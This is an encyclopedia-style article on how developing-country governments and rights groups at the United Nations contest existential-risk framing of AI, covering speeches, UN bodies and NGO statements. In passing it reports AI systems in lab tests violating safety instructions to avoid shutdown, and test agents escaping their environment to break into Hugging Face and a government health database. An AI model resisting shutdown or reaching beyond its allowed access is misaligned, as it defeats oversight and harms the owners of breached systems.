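# Global South and civil-society objections to existential-risk framing of AI at the United Nations

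## What is the dispute, and where in the United Nations does it take place?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a major subject at the United Nations in 2023, and governments, companies, researchers and campaigners have argued since then about which of its dangers should come first. Some stress that advanced AI might kill everyone or slip out of human control. A number of developing-country governments, digital-rights organisations and scholars object to existential-risk framing, which presents AI policy chiefly as the task of preventing extinction or loss of control. They say this framing reflects the concerns of rich countries and AI companies and draws attention away from surveillance, discrimination and exclusion. Others reply that present harms and future catastrophes share causes, and that some remedies would reduce both.

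Governments among the objectors mostly ask for access to the technology and a say in its rules, while rights organisations mostly ask that companies and states, including those in the developing world, answer for the harm they do. These demands can conflict, for example when a ministry wants to buy a camera system that a local rights group wants to ban.

### Existential, catastrophic and present harm

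An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In UN debate, the phrase usually refers to extinction or loss of human control over AI. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass death or the collapse of essential systems, even if humanity would survive it. Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause, especially surveillance, discrimination, exclusion and exploitative labour.

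The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's own expert body, gives examples of both present harm and catastrophic risk. Its example of present harm involves Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned a sentence telling patients that they had received intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Its example of catastrophic risk is an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions without wiping out humanity. The Panel reports that AI is steadily lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy a biological agent, though scientists still have a poor understanding of how large that danger is.

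The usual example of an existential risk is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and nobody can correct it or shut it down. The Scientific Panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The argument that such behavior could end humanity is about the future, and there is no past case to check it against.

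These categories overlap because "present" describes when a harm happens, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how large it is. An AI agent that ignores an instruction today is a small, present failure of control. The same failure in software that runs a power grid could be a catastrophe. Surveillance can grow in the same way. AI already allows governments to monitor whole populations, and the Scientific Panel warns that concentrated AI power could enable "authoritarian capture". If one such regime became worldwide and irreversible, it would meet the definition of an existential outcome even if everyone survived.

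### Who the parties are

"Global South" means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific; some organisations prefer "Global Majority". These countries negotiate at the UN mainly through the Group of 77 and China, which now has more than 130 members. The group issues joint statements, but developing countries often vote differently from one another. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. Mexico voted for the draft and Paraguay against. Zambia abstained, saying that poorer countries had no secured resources for taking part in the UN's next round of AI talks.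 The vote is decent evidence that the Global South is not a bloc, but poor evidence of what countries think about AI risk, since Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

Mentions of human rights do not split neatly between North and South either. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares statements from the UN's July 2026 talks. It found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, or in Japan's, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law.

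"Civil society" is at least as mixed. The term covers organisations independent of governments and companies, here mostly digital-rights, human-rights, labour and development groups. Some participants fit that description loosely. For example, the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) is a research centre at a law university in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) includes large technology companies as well as rights groups. The two jointly asked the UN to look beyond "frontier risks", the dangers of the most advanced models, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons (CCG and GNI, 2026).

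### What each UN body can do

The General Assembly is the only main UN body in which all 193 member states have a seat and one vote each, so developing countries hold the majority. It can create new bodies, approve budgets and adopt resolutions, but its resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations that do not bind states or companies. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the Assembly's president counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the September 2026 debate, up from five four years earlier.

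The Security Council has fifteen members and is responsible for international peace and security. It can make decisions that bind every state, including sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Two of the five are the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the Scientific Panel. Binding action that either country opposes is therefore hard to imagine. The Council can still hear evidence. In November 2026, a Microsoft executive told it that the median time from discovering a security weakness to a working attack had fallen below 24 hours, EconoTimes reported.

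Rights questions go to the Human Rights Council, a separate body of 47 states that the General Assembly elects. The Council can pass resolutions, open inquiries and appoint independent experts to report on a subject or a country. It cannot compel a government to stop using an AI system, or fine the company that sold it. The UN human rights office, under the High Commissioner for Human Rights, monitors abuses, publishes guidance and advises governments. The office has no enforcement power either, but campaigners can cite its documents. CCG and GNI, for example, recommended its 2023 taxonomy of AI risks as a model for the UN's wider work.

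The UN General Assembly set up two newer bodies that deal only with AI through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss cooperation. Its two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a non-binding summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also lead talks among governments towards "common understandings" on priorities. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first committed to the Dialogue.

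The Dialogue is open to every country, but under the resolution, travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary donations, which is the background to Zambia's complaint.

The General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three-year terms, on the Secretary-General's recommendation. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Eight current members come from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. Developing countries have 20 members in total, or 16 excluding China (two members), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Panel reviews existing research but cannot inspect companies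 or order tests. It publishes a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it.

Resolution 79/325 excludes military matters from both bodies' mandates. This rules out autonomous weapons, and the Scientific Panel interprets it as also ruling out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The exclusion affects both camps, since people who fear an AI-driven war and people who document the use of AI to pick targets in current wars must raise those concerns elsewhere.

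The resolution does not frame AI as a threat to survival, and the words "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" do not appear in it. It gives the Dialogue the aims of advancing the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is one of the Dialogue's seven themes, and human rights is another. The objectors' complaint therefore concerns which dangers experts, officials and company leaders put first when they speak about AI, not the mandate of these two bodies.

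### From the 2023 statement to the 2026 meetings

The best-known expression of the existential concern is a sentence of 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its text, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should rank as a global priority together with other dangers to whole societies, like nuclear war and pandemics. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and professors at Chinese universities.

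The sentence does not mention any present harm. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it is short because people find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and a short text might open the discussion. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety did call it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel. The Center is a non-profit, so it is also part of civil society in the plain sense of the term.

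The UN's own steps followed quickly:

- July 2023: the Security Council held its first meeting on AI.
- October 2023: Secretary-General António Guterres set up the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend forms of international governance.
- September 2024: the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, with its promise of a scientific panel and a dialogue.
- 26 August 2025: the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote.
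- 25 September 2025: the Assembly's president launched the Dialogue in New York, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* records.
- 1 July 2026: the Scientific Panel released its preliminary report. In the United Nations (2026) announcement, Bengio warned that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI, and Ressa spoke of risks to "our species".
- 6–7 July 2026: the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries; EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states.
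- 8 September 2026: the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued their 18-page summary. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

The Geneva meeting covered both sets of concerns. Guterres opened it by calling for a global governance system, a child-safety pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries and controls on autonomous weapons, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. One of the four thematic sessions was on safety.

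### Four claims inside one objection

People who object to existential-risk framing usually make several claims at once, and each could be true while the others are false. For instance, AI companies might profit from talk of extinction even if that talk took no attention from other issues. None of the claims implies that the danger is small, so a diplomat could accept all of them and still believe that AI might kill everyone.

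The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. To test it, researchers need to estimate what diplomats, journalists and funders would have attended to otherwise. They can compare speaking time, budgets, news coverage and legislation before and after 2023, or run experiments in which only some people read about extinction. A rise in talk of extinction proves little by itself, because the number of delegations raising AI has grown from five to 128, and with that much growth every AI topic can get more attention at once.

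The interest claim is that the framing serves AI companies and rich states. Relevant evidence includes who funds the research and the campaigns, what laws companies lobby for in private, and whether measures against extinction would burden the largest developers or shut out their smaller rivals. Executives' signatures on the 2023 statement show that they were willing to endorse the concern in public, but not that they gained from it. The claim also needs to be assessed separately for companies and states, since a rule that suits the US government may not suit a firm in California. A warning can be correct even if it benefits the person who gives it.

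The representation claim is that the people harmed by AI have too little say in deciding which risks matter. Part of this can be measured by counting seats, speaking slots and travel grants. The Scientific Panel cites an estimate by UN Trade and Development that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. That estimate predates the first Dialogue. Influence is harder to measure, because one would have to trace whether priorities changed once more countries took part. A government with a seat may also fail to represent the people it surveils or neglects.

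The definition claim is that the usual meaning of "existential" leaves out threats to the survival of particular peoples. If a people lost its language, its land or its members while the rest of humanity carried on, the loss would not count as existential under the standard definition. Readers can check part of this claim by looking at how UN documents and risk researchers use the word. Another part, whether AI endangers any people's survival and how, is a factual question. The Scientific Panel lists "cultural or linguistic erasure" among the outcomes to avoid. Whether such erasure deserves the same word as human extinction is a question of values.

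## What have developing-country governments said about catastrophic AI risk?

Ministers from developing countries have often spoken at the United Nations about the dangers of AI, but they have said very little about human extinction. Most have spoken about weapons, disinformation and dependence on foreign technology, and have asked for money, infrastructure and a role in writing the rules. Many also call for "human control", usually meaning that a person should decide whether a weapon fires. This is a separate concern from losing control of AI itself. Pakistan has raised both, and its recent speeches come closest to the existential concern.

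### The Security Council from 2023 to 2025

The agenda of the Security Council's first AI meeting, in July 2023, covered both opportunities and risks, according to Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if rich countries worried about control and poorer ones about rights. But two remarks are weak evidence, and China is not a typical developing country. Its metaphor could also describe any technology that develops faster than the rules governing it, even if the technology poses no catastrophic risk.

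The Council returned to the subject on 19 December 2024. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) counts 19 speakers in about two hours and twelve minutes, or roughly seven minutes each. Speakers had so little time that a minister's failure to mention a danger is weak evidence that the minister dismisses it.

The debate of 24 September 2025 is more informative, because the ministers had just heard the case for existential risk. Yoshua Bengio, who had not yet become co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told them that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years. He said it might then operate irreversibly outside anyone's control, and that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. The second expert they heard, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, raised different concerns. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international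 peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, records her saying that leading models work poorly in many languages other than English and that a handful of companies in a few countries build them.

Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, the president of Somalia, accepted that the experts had described "profound risk". He then listed three priorities: global standards for responsible use, fair access to AI, and attention to autonomous weapons, disinformation and interference in peace talks. Under the second, he used the phrase "digital colonialism" for a world in which outsiders, rather than the communities most affected, control the technology and the data. This complaint is about ownership, so it would apply even if advanced AI were perfectly safe. He asked for partnerships with the African Union and support for African plans that stress data sovereignty, meaning control over data about one's own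 people.

The main priority for Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, was investment in digital infrastructure and skills. He said that internet coverage was 38% in Africa, compared with a global average above 68%, and that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology. Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Attaf also wanted human beings to take every decision to use lethal force, and said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for military AI.

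Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Musa Kabba, made the speech that bears most directly on catastrophe. He began with the ships that carried Africans into slavery and the gunpowder that killed them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. That history, he said, made the subject "quite visceral" for Africans. The catastrophes he cited had already happened, and had happened to Africans rather than to humanity as a whole. He also warned about the use of generative AI in autonomous weapons and in the systems that control nuclear arms. Among other things, he asked for an outright ban on using such tools against civilians.

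Guyana and Panama were more interested in institutions. Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Hilton Todd, listed the exploitation of weapons of mass destruction among the possible misuses of AI, along with cyberwarfare and privacy infringements. He noted that parties to conflicts already use AI to evade sanctions, and suggested that the Council use AI to catch them. Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez of Panama said that private development of AI could not continue to escape public scrutiny, and called the lack of regulation a "systemic risk". He asked for an international regulatory framework and independent audits of AI systems. People who fear loss of control also ask for independent audits, but Martínez-Acha's reasons were transparency, disinformation and crime.

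Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, referring to the recent conflict between India and Pakistan, said that one nuclear-armed state had for the first time used autonomous munitions against another. He said it had also fired fast cruise missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, according to the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. This is one side's account of the conflict. Asif argued more broadly that AI makes war easier to start and leaves less time to decide. A government with minutes to judge whether an incoming missile is nuclear is more likely to judge wrongly, and a wrong judgement between nuclear powers could kill millions even if the machines work as their operators intended.

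Yemen's representative, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, raised a third kind of control. He pointed to Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea and warned that terrorists with AI could cause an escalation that governments might be unable to contain. Because he was worried about armed groups, anyone relying on a search for the word "control" in the record would wrongly count him among those who fear rogue AI.

### September 2026

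A year later, AI was one of the most common subjects in the General Assembly's annual debate. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised it, about two thirds of the 194 that gave statements, up from five delegations four years earlier. Even if every state outside the Group of 77 mentioned AI, roughly half of the 128 would still have come from the group. The count includes any mention of AI, whether a warning about loss of control, a request for data centres or a passing remark. The UN's own account of the debate listed control, accountability and equitable access as frequent themes. Shortly before the session, Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities.

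On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). France called the meeting after incidents over the summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

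Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council. None of the four came from a developing country. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists Bengio's three main threats as catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both asked for common standards and a way to report incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the American company that had been the victim in July, sounded most like a critic of existential-risk framing. He said the biggest risk was an "asymmetry" of powerful AI between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

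Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, objected to the role such meetings give countries like hers. She said developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", and should not simply receive standards they had not properly helped to write or see AI reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Her words come from Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story about that demand, so they may not show everything she said about risk. Her remarks closely fit the claim about representation, and the list of briefers that day was a fair example of her point.

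Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, addressed the substance in more detail. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), which dates the speech a day later, reports that his first priority was human judgement and control at every stage of AI design, development and use. He said people must be able to limit the speed and nature of what future AI systems can do, a demand that someone who feared human extinction could also make.

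By September, some leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for slower development at the frontier. Dar objected to letting a few actors set that pace while restrictions held everyone else back. He argued that this would widen existing divides and could turn a safety agenda into a means of technological exclusion. "The risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all", he said, so a handful of companies or capitals could not be the ones to decide how to manage them.

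Mohamud's claim to a share of the technology for Somalia does not depend on how dangerous AI is, whereas Dar's claim to a vote grows stronger as the danger grows, because people who might die from a decision have an obvious interest in who makes it. But Dar's argument does not show that a forum of 193 states would manage the danger well or quickly, and a government could accept both the risk and the right to a vote while doubting the forum. Pakistan also has its own interests at stake, since it is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative, and would presumably lose from restrictions on access to advanced AI.

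China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for development and safety to be given equal weight, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. In another Council debate, in November 2026, Pakistan again raised the issue of nuclear weapons. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that decisions to use them must stay under human control. He also asked for a ban on using AI against states' nuclear command systems, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). An attack on those systems could make a government doubt that it could still retaliate, which might tempt it to fire first.

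### Positions and requests

| Government or group | Date and forum | On extinction or loss of control | What it asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | July 2023 and September 2026, Security Council | AI should not become a "runaway horse" (2023) | Cooperation, with equal weight on development and safety (2026) | ThePrint; Xinhua |
| Algeria | September 2025, Security Council | Neither; humans must decide on lethal force | Infrastructure, equal access, state sovereignty over data | United Nations |
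| Guyana | September 2025, Security Council | Neither; AI could aid the exploitation of weapons of mass destruction | Inclusive standards, AI tools to enforce Council resolutions | United Nations |
| Panama | September 2025, Security Council | AI must never be above human beings | An international regulatory framework, independent audits | United Nations |
| Sierra Leone | September 2025, Security Council | Too little human agency in weapons and nuclear command threatens peace | Accountability for states and companies, a ban on use against civilians | United Nations |
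| Somalia | September 2025, Security Council | Neither; AI carries "profound risk" | Global standards, fair access, African control of data | United Nations |
| Yemen | September 2025, Security Council | Terrorists with AI could cause uncontrollable escalation | Collaboration that draws on its experience of Houthi attacks | United Nations |
| Pakistan | September 2025, September and November 2026, Security Council | All would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI; humans must limit future capabilities | Universal UN forums, no monopoly, human control of nuclear weapons | United Nations; Geo News; Geo News |
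| Democratic Republic of the Congo | September 2026, Security Council | No view quoted | A real part in writing standards | Dunya News |
| South Centre | July 2026, Global Dialogue | Neither | Finance, technology transfer, a part in setting safety approaches | South Centre |

None of these ten rejects the concern about catastrophic AI risk. Pakistan endorses a version of it, since Dar treated uncontrolled AI as a danger to everyone, though Geo News does not quote him on extinction. China's 2023 remark suggests a similar concern, but more vaguely. The president of Slovenia, a European Union member, was blunter than any of them, calling AI both an existential threat and one of the greatest opportunities of her generation.

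The outright rejection of existential-risk framing came from the United States. Its representative told the 2025 debate that fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" were dangers to progress, and United Nations press officers recorded "social equity" in the same list. In September 2026, President Donald Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", according to Dunya News. Because the American delegation also dismissed social equity, its position has little in common with that of governments that object to existential-risk framing because they want more attention to inequality.

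Among the other delegations, Algeria can fairly be said to rank access and voice above catastrophe, because Attaf named his main priority. For most of the others, that ranking is an inference from what they asked for. Mohamud put global standards ahead of access, and Kabba spoke at least as much about weapons and accountability as about development. A small state might also leave extinction to others for practical reasons. Somalia cannot slow down a laboratory in California, but it can ask for training, investment and a seat. A minister who thought loss of control quite likely might still use a seven-minute speech to make requests that somebody could grant.

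### AI as a development issue

The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It argues that most developing countries cannot build or govern AI systems and benefit little from them, so they risk depending on foreign products, some of which companies have trained on those countries' own national data. Because this dependence leaves them exposed to other people's decisions, the South Centre considers talks on AI governance legitimate only if developing countries take a substantive part with an equal voice.

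Seven requests follow:

1. Treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others mine their data and share in the proceeds.
2. Expand finance for AI infrastructure, including through a proposed Global Fund on AI.
3. Strengthen partnerships that build skills and institutions, including partnerships among developing countries.
4. Make knowledge sharing and technology transfer mandatory.
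5. Promote open-source AI, which countries can adapt to their own languages and needs without tying themselves to one supplier.
6. Aim for national rules that work together, not for identical rules everywhere.
7. Let developing countries take part in setting standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation.

The South Centre also wants institutions that can test and verify AI systems, and support for workers affected by AI. It does not mention extinction or loss of control.

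The case is strong on one point relevant to catastrophic risk. A government without people who can test a model has to rely on the company that made it, or on a foreign institute, to judge whether it is safe or dangerous. Building the capacity to test models would help a country deal with both a biased welfare system and a warning about biological weapons. The South Centre's request for a part in safety approaches suggests that it recognizes this.

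The South Centre's reasoning shows that developing countries need capacity, which few people dispute, but it gives less support for putting development ahead of catastrophic risk. Defending that ranking would require comparing what a country loses through exclusion with what it might lose in a catastrophe, allowing for how likely each is. The South Centre describes only the losses from exclusion. A country with few data centres would not escape an engineered pandemic, and would probably have fewer hospital beds than a richer country. However, there is no agreed probability of extinction, so a finance ministry cannot reliably weigh that risk against a known shortage of electricity.

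Estimates of the possible gains also vary enormously. According to Dunya News, the World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates that, under the right conditions, AI would make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade, or roughly 0.4% a year. If the IMF's estimate is closer to the truth, missing out on AI would be a real loss, but a smaller one than talk of a missed industrial revolution implies.

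Access also dominated the Global Dialogue as a whole. The legal analysis on EJIL: Talk! found that universal access to AI, and the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme that both fitted the UN's mandate and might produce commitments. Participants often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. This gap is only weak evidence of indifference, because the Dialogue's mandate excludes military matters and governments that wanted to discuss war could do so in the Security Council.

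### The Group of 77 and human rights

According to EJIL: Talk!, the Group of 77 and China's statement in Geneva did not mention human rights, "dignity" or "freedom". Türkiye and the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a set of states that promotes AI skills and infrastructure, also left out human rights. Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, did invoke human rights law.

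That membership probably explains the difference. The Group of 77 formed in 1964 to advance the shared economic interests of developing countries, and a joint statement has to suit every member. Nearly all of them want cheaper computing power and more training. They disagree about how far outsiders may judge a state's treatment of its citizens, and some use AI to monitor their own. It is therefore easiest to agree on a text about access, and a member that wants human rights in the record can add them in its own name, as Uruguay did.

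A less charitable explanation is that some members kept rights language out because they feared that donors would attach conditions to aid or that critics would cite the language against them. Some governments may well have done this, but the omission alone does not prove it. Japan also left out human rights, and it has no obvious reason to fear the phrase.

Several members of the group have also raised rights when speaking for themselves. In the Security Council in September 2025, Mohamud called for standards that address biased algorithms, privacy and the protection of vulnerable groups, and Martínez-Acha said that dignity and human rights must guide any development of AI. The United Nations transcript of that debate is evidence that the July 2026 statement is not the considered view of the whole Global South. However, leaders who raise these concerns at the United Nations may not act on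 them at home.

Governments and rights organisations can both say that talk of extinction crowds out their concerns, but they agree less on what they want instead. A government that wins its argument gets computing power, data and a vote, and can use all three against the people whom rights groups want to protect. The South Centre's first request shows how this could happen. If a state owns its national data as a sovereign resource, a foreign company may have to pay for a hospital's records. Many patients would welcome that, but the same principle gives them no right to stop their own government's ministry from using those records. Algeria's call for state sovereignty over data has the same ambiguity.

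Developing-country governments and rights organisations can also want different things from the UN's procedures. In September 2026 Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that dialogue on AI should be consensual and intergovernmental, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Such an arrangement could give a developing country a much greater say, but rights organisations would lose the place that the Global Dialogue gives them and the chance to contradict their own governments there. Not all developing-country bodies share Russia's view. The South Centre wants states and "all stakeholders" to share responsibility for governance.

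Kabba came closest to the rights groups' position on accountability, because he said that states as well as private actors should answer for harmful AI systems. But governments' interests can diverge from those of rights groups. Todd, for example, listed privacy infringements among the dangers of AI, and a few minutes later encouraged states to consider how they might use it for national security.

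## What have civil-society organisations objected to, and what do they ask for instead?

Some of the rights organisations now lobbying the UN first objected to existential-risk framing in a letter to the British government. In October 2023, more than 100 organisations wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, about the international AI safety summit he was about to host at Bletchley Park. They said the event was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced systems, and that the corporations building those systems were trying to shape the rules. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories wanted the summit to deal with algorithms that fire people, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and discredited police software that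 claims to predict crime.

Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* attributes the phrase "future, apocalyptic risks" to the letter, but it came from a separate comment by Abby Burke of Open Rights Group. The letter's signatories were milder. They did not deny existential risk, and argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This argument has some merit, because a regulator that has learned to inspect hiring software has trained staff, legal powers and some experience with uncooperative companies, though it may still have no expertise in engineered viruses.

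Sunak had said a few days earlier that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be serious enough to justify the summit's focus. He and his critics therefore both treated the danger as distant, but disagreed about whether its severity alone was reason enough to put it first.

Before the February 2025 summit in Paris, more than a hundred organisations published a blunter statement in *Le Monde*. They wrote that "the potential future existential risks posed by AI are a distraction" (European Civic Forum, *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system*, 2025). The harms they listed included biased welfare algorithms, surveillance, pollution and the underpayment of data workers in Kenya. Amnesty International's French section was among the lead signatories. Most of the others were European, but groups from Brazil, Nigeria, Morocco, Ghana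 and Bangladesh also signed.

The list is evidence that AI does harm now, but not that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from that harm. The signatories complained in their opening lines that political leaders saw AI only in terms of growth, productivity and profit. By their own account, then, it was mostly commercial ambition that drew attention away.

### The argument reaches the UN

In July 2023, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called for a global agreement on regulating AI. Amnesty International, the Indian group IT for Change, the Kenyan network KICTANet and dozens of other organisations and individuals supported him in AUDRi's *A global agreement on regulating AI, aligned with universal human rights*. They wanted companies and states to assess an AI system's effect on human rights before, during and after its use, and to ban or suspend any system that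 could not comply with human rights law. Their concerns did not include extinction or loss of control. In September 2026, however, Türk told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*).

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development that the United States had drafted. Nine organisations responded in ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*. They praised its call to stop using AI systems that cannot operate within human rights law. They objected to the lack of money for poorer countries, weak participation, a thin treatment of rights, and the assumption that technology can solve problems with political causes. They also objected to the exemption for military AI, since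 many systems have both civilian and military uses. They did not mention existential risk, but this is weak evidence of their views on it because the resolution was about development.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, criticised the existential-risk framing it found in the interim report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body. Its *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) called "existential threat" rhetoric dangerous because it distracts from existing problems and could justify harming people now for the sake of a greater good later. For example, a government might let a company copy millions of private medical records because faster research might prevent a future disaster. Human rights law does not allow this merely because the hoped-for benefit is large. The objection to harming people now would hold even if the rhetoric distracted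 nobody, but it applies only to people who would accept such harm, and someone can fear extinction without accepting it.

AlgorithmWatch also wanted major work on "yet unknowable harms" to begin only after existing problems had been tackled. That timetable is hard to accept because governments never finish tackling discrimination, so major work on the unknowable harms might never start.

Later that year, the international digital-rights organisation Access Now went further, dismissing "science fiction risks that will never materialize" in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*. It blamed some of the attention these risks receive on groups aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Access Now asked the UN to name the applications that are incompatible with human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance and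 predictive policing, and to take steps to prohibit them. It also wanted UN agencies to check the human rights effects of the technology they buy.

Access Now needed to justify the word "never" and did not. The claim also looks weaker since OpenAI's test agents escaped in July 2026. That incident was far from extinction, but it makes loss of control difficult to dismiss as fiction.

### AlgorithmWatch reconsiders the long term

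AlgorithmWatch signed the Paris statement but took a more careful position seven months later. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously. They object to policy that focuses solely on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities.

Their main target is longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. The reasoning they criticise starts with an estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction, say 1%, and multiplies it by the number of people who might otherwise live, which could be almost unlimited. The product is so large that it outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their basic rights. Loi and colleagues reply that the 1% comes from asking experts for their opinions about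 something that has never happened, so it can't be checked by repeated trials, as the odds of a coin flip can.

This is a good objection to false precision, but it weakens the case for longtermism more than the case for worrying about extinction. A 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today comes to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people, though the 1% would still be a guess. Loi and colleagues also think these calculations neglect slower routes to disaster, in which rights abuses weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against an existential threat.

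Kayser-Bril, also at AlgorithmWatch, is less measured. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes warnings of extinction as a corporate tactic that draws on popular films more than on facts.

### Written submissions in 2026

For the first Global Dialogue, the UN gave these organisations a questionnaire that limited most answers to 300 words. Existential risk was not among its themes, so the organisations raised it only if they chose to.

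When asked whose voices were missing from global discussions, the Global South Alliance answered in part by objecting to which risks those discussions cover. Its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) urged governments to move beyond the "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" of past summits and deal with harms that people in the Global South already experience, including exploitation in data work and unequal access to education. The Alliance wrote that governance should not be "shaped primarily by hypothetical future risks", which gives such risks lower priority but does not reject them.

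The Alliance also chose "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" as one of its four priorities, but it defined trustworthiness to include democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical reliability. It did not choose capacity-building, the theme closest to what most developing-country governments had requested, although it asked for finance and training elsewhere in the form.

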